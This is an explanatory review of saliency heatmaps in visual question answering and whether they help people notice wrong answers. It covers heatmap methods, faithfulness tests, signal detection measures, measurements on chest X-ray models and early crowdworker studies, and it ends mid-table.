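# Do saliency heatmaps help people notice wrong answers in visual question answering?

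## What a heatmap shows, and how error detection is measured

In visual question answering (VQA), a computer model answers a question about an image, such as what a sign says or what colour a car is. The answer is usually short and sometimes wrong, and nothing in its wording reveals the error. Developers therefore often add a heatmap, also called a saliency map, which is a colour overlay marking the parts of the image that some method scores as important for the model's answer. They hope that people who can see where an answer came from will judge better whether to believe it.

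*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) includes an example that shows why this might fail. The image shows a dump truck, and the question is "What kind of truck is this?" The model answers "pickup", but the heatmap lies on the truck, which is where a person would need to look to answer the question. Someone who doesn't know trucks well, and who takes the heatmap as a sign of competence, then has a reason to believe a wrong answer.

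### From image to answer

VQA models of the 2010s picked their answers from a fixed list. Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) showed people a typical one in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*. One network turned the image into a 14 × 14 grid of features, and another turned the question into a single list of numbers. A third component weighted the grid cells according to the question, and a classifier chose among 3,000 candidate answers. Ray and colleagues used a later design with 3,129 candidates.

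Most VQA systems are now vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pipeline. An image encoder divides the picture into a square grid of patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. A connector converts these lists into image tokens, which have the same format as the tokens a language model uses for pieces of words. The system places the image tokens before the question's tokens, and the language model then writes the answer one token at a time. In LLaVA-1.5, an open model that Zhang and colleagues studied, the grid has 24 × 24 patches, so the whole picture becomes 576 tokens.

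Newer models accept larger images, but they still limit image size. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *ViRA* that Qwen3.5, which uses one token for each patch of 32 × 32 pixels, would need about 44,000 tokens for a 45-megapixel photograph. Models therefore shrink large photographs. At the 3.8-megapixel limit of Claude Haiku 5.5, a detail 50 pixels wide in that photograph ends up about 15 pixels wide. This matters for heatmaps because a model can use the right part of an image and still have too little detail there to answer correctly. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an older model, BLIP-2, gave the type of a small bird as "white". As they zoomed in, the model assigned more and more probability to the correct answer, "egret".

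### How the heatmaps are made

The cheapest heatmap is an attention map. Inside a language model, each token gathers information from the tokens before it, and attention weights set the proportions. For the token at position $i$ the model computes a vector $u_i$, and for every token $j$ that it can draw on, a vector $v_j$. The weight is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot v_j/\sqrt{D})}{\sum_m \exp(u_i \cdot v_m/\sqrt{D})}$$

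where $D$ is the length of the vectors. The weights are positive and add up to one. To draw a map, one takes the position from which the model produces the first token of its answer, reads off its weights on the image tokens, and colours each patch accordingly.

A heatmap has to select from or combine many sets of weights, because a model has dozens of layers and each layer contains several "heads" that compute attention separately. Zhang and colleagues average over the heads and then either pick one layer, using a small set of test questions, or average over all the layers. In their baseline, Ray and colleagues averaged over all heads of the last layer. Ray and colleagues describe choosing layers and heads by visual inspection as common practice. Maps chosen this way call for some caution, since they tend to look right because somebody picked them for that.

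A bright spot on a raw attention map may also mark a patch that the model didn't need for its answer. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that certain image tokens, in fixed places, draw high attention whatever word the model is processing, even when they have nothing to do with that word. They call these tokens visual attention sinks. Removing them did not hurt the model's performance.

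Relative attention is one repair. Zhang and colleagues run the model twice on the same image, once with the real question $q$ and once with a neutral request $q'$, "Write a general description of the image." They then divide the first map by the second, patch by patch:

$$A_{\text{rel}}(x,q) = \frac{A(x,q)}{A(x,q')}$$

Suppose a sink in the corner of the truck picture gets a weight of 0.10 in both runs, while a patch on the truck gets 0.02 for the question and 0.005 for the description. The raw map is brightest in the corner, but on the relative map the corner scores 1 and the truck patch scores 4.

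Grad-CAM takes another route. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, the standard image models of the time. The last convolutional layer of such a network holds many small grids called feature maps, each responding to some visual pattern. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th of these and $y^c$ the score that the model gives to answer $c$. The gradient $\partial y^c/\partial A^k_{ij}$ tells how much the score would rise if the value of the feature map at row $i$, column $j$ rose slightly. Averaging it over all $Z$ cells of the grid gives one weight per feature map, and the heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps with negative values set to zero:

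$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

The ReLU removes the negative values because they probably belong to other answers. Since the formula starts from the score of a particular answer, Grad-CAM can also draw maps for answers that the model did not give. When Selvaraju and colleagues asked a VQA model about the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" highlighted the red lower part and the map for "yellow" highlighted the yellow cap. For the truck, one could compare the maps for "pickup" and "dump". Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to VLMs by multiplying each attention weight by its gradient and again dropping the negative values.

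The last family of methods uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Occlusion covers a patch of the image with grey, asks the question again, and records how far the score of the original answer falls. Repeating this for each cell of an 8 × 8 grid takes 65 runs, including one on the untouched image. Occlusion misses evidence that the image repeats. If two signs both name the street, covering either one leaves the score unchanged, so the heatmap highlights neither. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) develops a more elaborate version for free-form answers. It uses optimisation to find the heatmap whose top pixels, when deleted, lower the model's score the most, and combines this with the reverse operation, inserting pixels.

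Attention maps and Grad-CAM need the model's weights and internal values, so outsiders can't make them for a closed commercial model that returns only text and, in some cases, token probabilities. Covering parts of the image still works, and so does a method from *AnswerMap* (2026). It cuts the image into horizontal and vertical strips, shows the model one strip at a time, and measures the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the strip contains the thing in question. The value of each grid cell is the probability of "yes" for its row times the probability of "yes" for its column. With 16 calls, this produced an 8 × 8 map for the closed model GPT-6-sol from token probabilities alone.

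### Faithful and merely sensible

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used to produce its answer. An explanation can look sensible without being faithful. Nearly everyone will find a heatmap reasonable if it highlights the truck in the truck picture, but they are judging it by their own knowledge of the question, and the same map would look just as reasonable if a person had painted it by hand.

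The usual test of faithfulness is to delete what the map highlights and see whether the answer changes. *AnswerMap* reports such a test on the open model Qwen3-VL-4B, using 400 correctly answered questions about text in images. The experimenters greyed out the eight highest-scoring cells of an 8 × 8 grid. The answer changed in 53.4% of cases for the strip method, 48.8% for occlusion, 36.8% for a gradient-based method, and 18.8% for attention from the best layer. Greying out a random region of the same size changed the answer in 8.2% of cases. On a second set of questions, about objects and their relations, attention did no better than the random region (3.0% against 4.5%).

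These figures come from the developers of a competing method, and deletion suits methods that work by changing the image. The figures also don't show that attention maps in general are unfaithful. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) presents a VLM with a component for locating visual evidence. Masking the regions picked out by this component's attention cut accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking random regions cut it only to 77.7%. Faithfulness seems to need checking for each model and each way of drawing the map.

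Whether a map is faithful is also a separate question from whether it helps people catch errors. To show this, Ray and colleagues trained a second network that predicted with about 70% accuracy whether the VQA model would fail. They then drew a neat blob in the centre of the image when this network predicted success and random noise when it predicted failure. These maps were unrelated to the regions the VQA model used, but they would still help a viewer spot errors, and they scored far higher than any real attention map on the team's automated measure of helpfulness. In the truck example, even a perfectly faithful map would show only that the answer depended on the truck, not whether the model recognised it as a truck.

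### Four combinations of answer and heatmap

An answer is right or wrong, and a heatmap is on target or off-focus, meaning that its strongest values lie outside the relevant region. Ray and colleagues set out the four combinations and asked how people read them. They measured how closely each attention map agreed with a record of where humans had looked to answer the same question, and found that people expected a correct answer more often when the agreement was high. Viewers, in other words, treat "right place" as "right answer". That rule of thumb gives these results:

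| | Heatmap on target | Heatmap off-focus |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Viewer trusts it, correctly | Viewer doubts a right answer |
| **Wrong answer** | Viewer trusts a wrong answer | Viewer doubts it, correctly |

Intuition works when a right answer has an on-target map or a wrong answer has an off-focus one, but it fails in the other two cells. The truck example is in the lower left cell, where the answer is wrong but the map is on target. For this case, Ray and colleagues proposed error maps, which highlight the regions that lead a second, trained model to predict an error.

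The upper right cell, a correct answer with an off-focus heatmap, can occur when a model guesses correctly. Lin and colleagues took a street photograph of a woman holding up a small device and prepared three versions, in which the device was a smartphone, a calculator or a TV remote. Without a zoom tool, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna answered "smartphone" to all three. That answer is correct for the first version, but the models could have reached it from common sense about what people hold up in the street, and may not have used the pixels of the device at all. A faithful heatmap of such a guess might well miss the device. A viewer who then doubted the answer would be wrong, even though they had correctly suspected how the model reached it. An off-focus map may also just be a bad map, with an attention sink as its brightest point.

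The usefulness of the rule of thumb depends on how often each cell occurs, and therefore on whether heatmaps differ between right and wrong answers. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that they do, since it reports that VLMs often identify the right evidence but fail to use it.

### Two kinds of test

Experimenters have measured error detection in two ways. In success prediction, people judge whether the model will answer correctly before they have seen its answer. In a trial of the study by Alipour and colleagues, the participant saw the image, the question and one or more explanations, rated how helpful each explanation was, predicted whether the system would get the question right, and stated their confidence. The screen then showed the true answer and the system's top five answers with their probabilities. Participants in the control condition did the same without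 explanations.

In answer checking, people see the model's answer and judge it or use it. This is closer to how people use these models in practice. Viewers who can tell a dump truck from a pickup don't need a heatmap to reject the answer "pickup" for a picture of a dump truck. The heatmap can help only when viewers are unsure, for example because the detail is small or the subject is unfamiliar. It can also lead viewers to accept a wrong AI answer, which is called overreliance and has no exact counterpart in success prediction.

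Results from one kind of test may not carry over to the other. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two directly, using photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. In one experiment, participants saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's decision. Since the decision was yes or no, this amounted to predicting whether the AI would be right. In the other, they made the decision themselves after seeing the AI's recommendation. The AI's explanation was either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In the first task, participants trusted and preferred the similar meals. In the second, they trusted and preferred the ingredient lists but caught the AI's errors better with the similar meals. The study did not test heatmaps, but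 it is a good reason not to pool results from the two kinds of test, or to take people's liking for an explanation as a sign that it works.

### Separating better judgment from more suspicion

If people with heatmaps reject more wrong answers than people without them, the heatmaps could be helping them tell wrong answers from right ones. The heatmaps could also be making them warier of all answers, in which case they will reject more right answers too. Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception, distinguishes between these two effects.

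The theory assumes that each answer leaves the viewer with some amount of suspicion, and that the viewer flags the answer as wrong when the suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong answers arouse more suspicion on average, but the two bell-shaped distributions overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their centres in units of their common spread. Response bias is a matter of where the viewer puts the threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, which for the present purpose read

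$$d' = z(\text{share of wrong answers flagged}) - z(\text{share of right answers flagged})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{share of wrong answers flagged}) + z(\text{share of right answers flagged})\right]$$

Here $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 30% becomes about −0.52 and 70% becomes about +0.52. A d′ of zero means the viewer cannot tell wrong answers from right ones. The viewer is reluctant to flag answers as wrong when $c$ is positive and inclined to when it is negative.

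A person who flags 50% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones has a d′ of 0 − (−0.52), or about 0.52. A second person who flags 70% of the wrong answers and 50% of the right ones has the same d′, 0.52 − 0. He looks clearly better on a measure of overreliance, since he accepts 30% of the wrong answers and she accepts 50%, but he is no better at telling wrong answers from right ones. He catches more errors because his threshold for flagging is lower ($c$ is about −0.26, against +0.26 for her), which also leads him to reject more right answers. If the model is right 80 times in 100, she catches 10 of the 20 errors and rejects 24 right answers, while he catches 14 errors and rejects 40 right answers. A heatmap that improved her discrimination might lead her to flag 70% of the wrong answers and still only 30% of the right ones, for a d′ of about 1.05.

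Plain accuracy is also not enough, because it depends on how often the model errs. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, both of these people judge 60% of cases correctly. When the model is right 80% of the time, she scores 66% and he scores 54%, although neither has changed how they judge answers. An experiment needs to report both shares, or equivalently, people's accuracy on right answers and on wrong answers separately.

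The d′ measure assumes that suspicion has the same spread for right and wrong answers, which may not be true. It also can't be calculated when someone flags everything or nothing, because $z$ is then infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), which used d′ for people sorting images into hazardous and safe, applies the usual correction, replacing a share of 0 with 0.5/n and a share of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where $n$ is the number of trials. With few trials per person, this correction can change the result considerably.

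Suppose a viewer follows the rule of thumb strictly, flagging an answer if and only if its heatmap is off-focus. The shares of wrong and right answers she flags then equal the rates at which heatmaps are off-focus for each. If both rates are 30%, her d′ is zero, however carefully she looks. If a designer switches to a method whose heatmaps miss the relevant region half the time for both kinds of answer, she will catch 50% of the errors instead of 30%, but she will also flag 50% of the right answers, so her d′ will still be zero.

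## Measurements on models: does the highlighted place differ when the answer is wrong?

Viewers can use the location of a heatmap to catch errors only if it highlights irrelevant parts of the image more often when the answer is wrong than when it is right. This report therefore covers measurements on models before experiments with people.

Heatmaps for wrong and right answers have to differ a lot to help a viewer spot errors, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. If the heatmap is off-focus for 32% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones, then 64 wrong answers and 240 right ones have off-focus heatmaps. An answer with an off-focus heatmap then has a 21% chance of being wrong (64 in 304), barely above the 20% the viewer would assume without a heatmap. If the rates are instead 80% and 15%, the counts are 160 and 120. An off-focus heatmap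 then raises the chance of an error to 57%, and an on-target one lowers it to about 6%. A viewer who flags exactly the off-focus cases has a d′ of about 0.06 in the first situation and 1.88 in the second, though 43% of the answers she flags in the second are right.

### An older model compared with human attention

Ray and colleagues measured this difference on their own VQA model. They gave each heatmap a relevance score, which is its Spearman rank correlation with a record of where people looked to answer the same question. Their heatmaps have 7 × 7 cells. To get the score, one ranks the 49 cells by brightness in the heatmap, ranks them again by human attention, and compares the two rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of cell $i$ and no cells tie, the score is

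$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}, \qquad n = 49$$

The rank correlation equals 1 when the two rankings agree completely, is around 0 when they are unrelated, and equals −1 when one reverses the other. Ray and colleagues chose ranks over raw values because raw values also depend on how peaked the attention is, which doesn't affect the order of the regions. The human records come from *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2016), for which Das and colleagues showed people a blurred image with a question and let them sharpen the parts they needed.

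The average relevance was 0.32 for right answers and 0.31 for wrong ones. How useful that gap is to a viewer depends on how much the scores vary from question to question. If their standard deviation were 0.2 (another invented number), the d′ would be 0.05, about as bad as in the first example above.

This comparison alone is limited evidence. A rank correlation counts the order of the dull cells as much as the order of the bright ones, but viewers mostly notice the bright ones, so the brightest spot could differ more between right and wrong answers than the averages suggest. Each heatmap was also an average over all heads in the last layer, and other heads of the same model might separate right from wrong answers better. Both averages are low, so many right answers must have come with heatmaps that disagreed with where people looked.

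### Right place, wrong answer in newer models

VLMs work differently from Ray and colleagues' model, and their attention maps can be much better at highlighting the relevant region. However, this does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know why VLMs fail on small details: do they not find the detail, or do they find it and fail to make it out? They used TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, where a box marks the text that contains the answer. For each question they added up the relative attention inside that box, $B$, and divided it by the average for all boxes $B'$ of the same size in the same image:

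$$\text{attention ratio} = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} A_{\text{rel}}(i)}{\text{mean}_{B'} \sum_{i \in B'} A_{\text{rel}}(i)}$$

A ratio of 1 means the correct box gets no more attention than an average box. In all four open models examined (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL), the ratio was well above 1 in most layers, and it was similarly high whether the answer was right or wrong.

If the models find the text, they may still fail because they see it in too little detail, and a second experiment supports this. Zhang and colleagues cut out a square around the correct box, enlarged it, and gave it to the model along with the original image. Where the text took up less than 0.5% of the picture, accuracy rose from 12% to 56% for BLIP-2, from 39% to 70% for LLaVA-1.5, and from 66% to 76% for GPT-4o. Where the text took up at least 5%, LLaVA-1.5 gained only six points. Cropping also shows the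 model where to look, so this experiment alone can't separate failures to find the text from failures to read it. Together with the attention ratios, though, it suggests that for many wrong answers about small text, the heatmap highlights the right place.

*Seeing but Not Believing* measures attention layer by layer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the early layers attend overwhelmingly to the text of the question. The image receives more attention in deeper layers, but the average text token receives more than the average image token in every layer. Within the image, the first layer spreads attention almost evenly over the patches, the next layers show no clear pattern, and the deeper ones (roughly layers 16 to 26) concentrate it on a few patches that mostly match the evidence.

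The experimenters then took questions from VisualCOT, a dataset in which people have drawn boxes around the evidence for each answer, and separated the cases that a model got right from those it got wrong. In both groups, and in several model families, the deeper layers gave evidence patches much more attention than other patches. The examples of errors include a refusal to answer despite the evidence, an incomplete answer, and an invented one. In the last, the picture contained the brand name "logitech", and a heatmap over it would have looked sensible, but the model answered "nano receiver", probably because the two often occur together in its training text.

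This result shows that the evidence gets more attention than the rest of the picture even when the answer is wrong. It may still get less attention than when the answer is right, and a viewer could use that difference. The finding by Zhang and colleagues that attention is similarly strong in both cases addresses the question more directly, but like the first result, it concerns averages over many questions. Neither result gives the shares of right and of wrong answers with an off-focus heatmap, which are needed for the calculation at the start of this section. Both also rely heavily on questions about written text, where the relevant region is small and well defined. The results might differ for questions like "Is this person happy?" or "Is it safe to cross?"

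*Seeing but Not Believing* also tests whether a model answers better when its own attention is used to edit the image. It draws a heatmap from the layers whose attention best matched the evidence, darkens the parts of the image that the heatmap leaves out, and has the model answer again. Averaged over four sets of questions, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 73.4% to 78.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 69.3% to 75.3% for Gemma 3 27B. These gains suggest that the models sometimes attended to the evidence even when they answered wrongly, because otherwise the darkening would have hidden the evidence and probably not helped. But the new prompt also included an instruction to use only words from the picture, which may account for some of the gain. For the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models, the heatmaps came from Qwen2.5-VL because of memory limits, so their gains don't show where those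 models' own attention went.

The choice of layers strongly affects how well a heatmap marks the evidence. A heatmap can be scored by the probability that a randomly chosen evidence patch is brighter than a randomly chosen other patch, so a useless heatmap scores 50%. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, *Seeing but Not Believing* reports 57% when attention is averaged over all layers and 79% when the layers are selected and the result is cleaned up. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures are 60% and 80%. Each pair of figures comes from the same model and questions, so whether a viewer sees an on-target or off-focus heatmap can depend on the method the designer chose in advance.

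Better layers may not help viewers catch errors, though. If the attention in those layers falls on the relevant evidence whether the answer is right or wrong, viewers will accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

One exception is CoExVQA, a system whose answer regions do differ between right and wrong answers. *CiteVQA* (2026) found a different mismatch, in which right answers came with wrong citations. That result doesn't directly apply to heatmaps, because citations are part of a model's output, while heatmaps are computed by a separate method.

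### Answers that barely depend on the image

A model may also answer without making much use of the picture. Attention maps in particular can hide this. Attention weights always add up to one, and most displays scale the colours to the brightest patch, so the map will have a bright spot even if the image hardly influenced the answer.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (*Mirage*, 2026) wrote questions about images in 20 categories, sent them to models with no image, and counted how often the models described visual details without any sign of doubt. The leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did so in over 60% of cases on average. With extra instructions of the kind people commonly use when testing models, most did so in 90% to 100% of cases.

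Asadi and colleagues then removed the images from six existing benchmarks and divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. Across four models the ratio averaged 70–80%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end. They also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, ReXVQA. On the held-out test questions it outperformed all the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. GPT-5.1 was less accurate when told that there was no image and that it should guess than when the missing image wasn't mentioned. The usual check for questions answerable without the image therefore probably misses many of them.

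These results are alarming about benchmarks, but they don't show that the models ignore the images they are given. A model that can guess an answer from the question alone may still use the image when it has one. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions also raise the ratio. Testing whether a particular answer depended on the image requires changing the image and checking whether the answer changes.

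Genpei Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, did this for six open VLMs. His procedure takes the main noun phrase from the question ("spoon" in "Is there a spoon in the image?"), uses a detector to find the corresponding region, and blurs it. The Visual Sensitivity Index is then the change in the model's probabilities for the next token, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\text{VSI} = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{p_{\text{blur}}(t)}$$

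Here $p(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ with the original image, and $p_{\text{blur}}(t)$ is its probability with the blurred one. Zhang calls a case insensitive if the index is below 0.05. Between 40% and 97% of cases were insensitive, depending on the model and the benchmark. Blurring the whole image instead left only about 6% of cases insensitive in the one model for which he reports the comparison.

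The threshold for "insensitive" allows some noticeable shifts. With two possible answers and natural logarithms, a fall in the preferred answer's probability from 90% to 78% gives an index of 0.05. But in 83 insensitive cases, blurring changed the models' most likely token only 2% to 11% of the time. A simple classifier using the output of each model's own image encoder could tell the blurred images from the originals with 72% to 79% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The language model's answer therefore mostly didn't reflect a difference that was present in the encoder's output.

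Insensitive answers were more often wrong on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, but not on MMVP, which tests simple visual distinctions. Over all six models, the least sensitive cases had about 1.7 times as many errors as the most sensitive on POPE, and about the same number on MMVP. Qwen3-VL-8B made errors in 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of POPE cases and in none of the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, it made errors in 15% of the least sensitive fifth and 25% of the most sensitive.

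The best results came from Qwen2.5-VL-32B on multiple-choice questions about mathematics and science, where a randomly chosen wrong answer was less sensitive to blurring than a randomly chosen right one about 85% of the time. But these results come from 34 and 46 questions and from blurring the whole image, and LLaVA-1.5 showed the opposite tendency on the mathematics questions. The model's own probability for its top answer was the best warning sign of a wrong answer in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark that Zhang compared.

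An occlusion heatmap of an answer that is insensitive to blurring would be nearly flat, unless the display stretches the colours. Viewers might take a flat heatmap as a warning that the answer may be wrong, and for some models and questions that would be justified. But a right answer can also stay the same after blurring, for instance because the object is still recognisable or the rest of the scene reveals the answer.

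### Chest X-rays

Medical images are a useful test because radiologists have marked where the disease is in thousands of them. A team led by Parameswari Krishnamurthy at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad compared the heatmaps of four VLMs with such markings: MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5. A Russian technology report, *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), gives the main findings of the study, which was accepted at the medical imaging conference MICCAI 2026. MAIRA-2 matched the radiologists' markings best, followed by MedGemma and then the two LLaVA models. On typical cases, however, the models' attention was no more accurate than a simple template of where a disease usually occurs. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma located the disease from the image itself only on cases that departed clearly from the average.

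A heatmap that follows such a template will usually look right, even to a viewer who knows the anatomy, because the disease usually does occur there. It would be least helpful when the model has named a disease that the patient doesn't have. The New Indian Express quotes Syed Faizan, the study's principal investigator, as suggesting that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. When the team removed the diagnostic information, localisation got worse. If this is how the models work, a wrong diagnosis would put the heatmap where the wrongly named disease tends to occur. However, the audit examined where the heatmaps lie and didn't test whether they move when the diagnosis is wrong.

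In a part of the study with 124 cases, two radiologists also judged the heatmaps and preferred MedGemma's to MAIRA-2's. The researchers suggest that radiologists want to see the area around an abnormality to judge how far it extends, so a broader heatmap may be more useful than one that fits tightly around the lesion. This is a problem for all the measurements in this section that score heatmaps by their overlap with a box, because users may find a low-scoring heatmap fine or a high-scoring one poor.

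The overlap can also be much worse than in the Hyderabad audit. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) found that 3.7% of MedGemma's attention fell inside the radiologists' boxes on 637 X-rays. That is less than fell inside boxes of the same kind that the experimenters had shifted (4.2%) or placed at random (4.8% and 5.2%). Trying other layers didn't change this. On a second set of 643 cases with exact outlines, none of the heatmap methods for VLMs put more than 22% of its total brightness inside the outline. The brightest point did better, falling inside the outline in 44% to 51% of cases when the experimenters multiplied attention by its gradient. If a model's heatmaps are off-focus nearly all the time, an off-focus heatmap can't be a strong sign of a wrong answer, since most right answers have one too.

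Ordinary image classifiers, which assign diagnoses without taking questions, do better, but their results depend on the disease. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), the brightest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the radiologists' outline for 57.5% of findings with one network, DenseNet-121, and 38.1% with another, ViT-B/16. Radiologists who marked the single most representative point hit the outline 88.8% of the time. The rate varied widely between diseases. DenseNet-121 was on target in 96.4% of cases of an enlarged heart at one hospital, but in only 5.3% of cases of thickened lung lining in a Vietnamese dataset. Anyone who took an off-target heatmap as a sign of error would doubt nearly every finding of thickened lung lining in that dataset, and would mostly be detecting the type of disease.

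### Do the heatmaps reflect what the models used?

Right and wrong answers might have similar heatmaps because the models use the same regions in both cases, or because the heatmaps don't faithfully show which regions the models use. Researchers have used several kinds of test to try to tell which.

The crudest test is to break the model on purpose. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, and drew the heatmaps again. A heatmap that hardly changes can't be explaining anything the network learned, and it will look as convincing for a wrong answer as for a right one. Some popular methods failed, including Guided Backpropagation, whose heatmaps mostly trace the outlines of objects. Grad-CAM passed, but passing shows only that the heatmap depends on the weights in some way.

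Attention sinks and other effects produce stray bright patches in attention maps. Zhang and colleagues point to work suggesting that such models use a few image tokens as "registers" to store information about the whole picture. *Seeing but Not Believing* suggests that a patch of background may also attract attention because its texture or edges resemble those of the evidence. Its method replaces any patch more than ten times as bright as every neighbouring patch with the local average. Without this step, the gain from darkening the image outside the highlighted area shrank by about 2.5 points.

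Tests that alter the image are more demanding. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) introduces a benchmark that keeps only questions where editing the marked regions changes the model's answer and editing the background doesn't, so the marked regions are known to affect its answer. Heatmaps from attention heads still overlapped poorly with these regions. The shared area was between 16% and 20% of the combined area, depending on the part of the chest. For two regions of equal size, 18% would mean that about 30% of each lies inside the other.

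The benchmark may be too strict, though. The editing covers all the marked regions of a question at once, and 45% of the questions have more than two. If the model relied on only one of them, a perfectly faithful heatmap would highlight that one and get a low score. The people who made the comparison also developed a rival method, MedFocus, which had the best overlap in every region.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) compares models with people, which most such tests do not do. Three human readers and several models answered about 80 questions on chest X-rays. The experimenters then covered either the relevant region or a corner of the image, and counted how many of the correct answers changed.

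| | Correct answers | Changed when the relevant region was covered | Changed when a corner was covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three readers | 76.3% | 27.9% | 6.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 66.3% | 43.4% | 7.5% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| MedGemma-27B-text | 83.8% | 0% | 0% |

The last model takes only text, so covering the image could not have affected it, yet it answered as well as the human majority (the difference could be due to chance). LLaVA-Med-7B takes images, but covering them didn't change its answers either. A model that said "yes" to every question would produce the same row if all the questions were about diseases that were present. A heatmap would not explain these answers, even if it highlighted the right place.

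The human row is more surprising because the readers did look at the X-rays, yet nearly three quarters of their correct answers stayed the same after the relevant region was covered. They may have used signs elsewhere in the picture or knowledge of what is common. So when an answer stays the same after a region is covered, the region may still have played a part in it, for people or for models. By this measure, MedGemma-1.5-4B depended on the relevant region more than the readers did, and it was right less often.

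## Experiments in which people predict whether the model will be right

If a model's heatmaps look much the same for right and wrong answers, they shouldn't help people predict when the model will fail. Five studies published between 2018 and 2021 address this, with conflicting results. All five used older models that chose each answer from a fixed list of 1,000 to 3,129 options. These models could make crude, repeated errors, such as answering "2" to many questions that begin with "How many", and people could learn to expect them. Current VLMs make different mistakes, so the numbers below may not apply to them.

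### Heatmaps compared with practice

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, gave each of 280 crowdworkers a single question, such as "What room is this?" or "Is it raining?", and 100 images. For each image, the worker predicted whether a VQA model would answer correctly. The first 50 images were practice and the last 50 were the test. In a harder version of the task, workers had to pick the model's exact answer from its list of 1,000. Workers did not see the model's answer before responding, but some got feedback after each practice image and a running score.

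Some workers also saw one of three explanations: an attention map over the image and the words of the question, a Grad-CAM heatmap for the model's top answer, or a bar chart of the model's probabilities for its top five answers, with the answers left out.

Feedback made workers' predictions much more accurate. Someone who predicted success every time would have been right in 58.3% of cases. Workers without feedback reached 62.7%, and feedback added another 13.1 percentage points. In the harder task, it raised accuracy from 21.3% to 51.1%. The explanations made no statistically significant difference in either task, whether workers saw them throughout, only during practice, or, for workers without feedback, only during the test.

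Feedback probably helped more than it would in ordinary use, because each worker saw the same question a hundred times. Workers could learn, for example, that this model usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed.

The study could also have missed a modest benefit from heatmaps. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the study, reports that two workers did each combination of question and condition. With seven questions, there were 14 workers and 700 test predictions per condition. Even if the predictions were independent, the margin of error on the difference between two conditions would be about 4.5 points at 75% accuracy, and differences between workers make it larger. The experimenters would probably not have detected a three-point rise in accuracy from heatmaps.

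There is some evidence that the heatmaps held information that workers didn't use. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained small neural networks to do the workers' task. A network given the question and image features predicted the model's success with 65% accuracy, and one given the question and the Grad-CAM heatmap reached 73.1%. However, the networks learned from about 81,000 examples, while a worker had 50, and the networks may have used patterns that nobody could see in a colour overlay. When the experimenters tried the task themselves, they found it easy to imagine patterns in the explanations. One worker who had seen an explanation commented that the model could look at the right spot and still guess wrong.

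In the 2017 version, Chandrasekaran and colleagues also asked 88 people, who had no practice or explanations, to predict whether the model would be right on 1,000 image-question pairs. The participants expected a correct answer in 75.5% of cases, but the model was right in 61.5%. Their accuracy was 59.9%, or 54.2% if the model's right and wrong answers are weighted equally. These figures imply that they expected the model to fail on about 30% of the questions it got wrong and 21% of those it got right. That gives a d′ of about 0.27 and a strong bias towards expecting success ($c$ is about 0.66).

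People who start out this optimistic can catch many more errors just by becoming more cautious.

### A plain heatmap against no heatmap

Ray and colleagues made the cleanest comparison. One group of crowdworkers saw only the image and the question, and a separate group also saw the model's standard attention map. Both groups predicted whether the model would answer correctly and earned a bonus that depended on the accuracy of their predictions. Five workers judged each image-question pair.

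| | No heatmap | Attention map |
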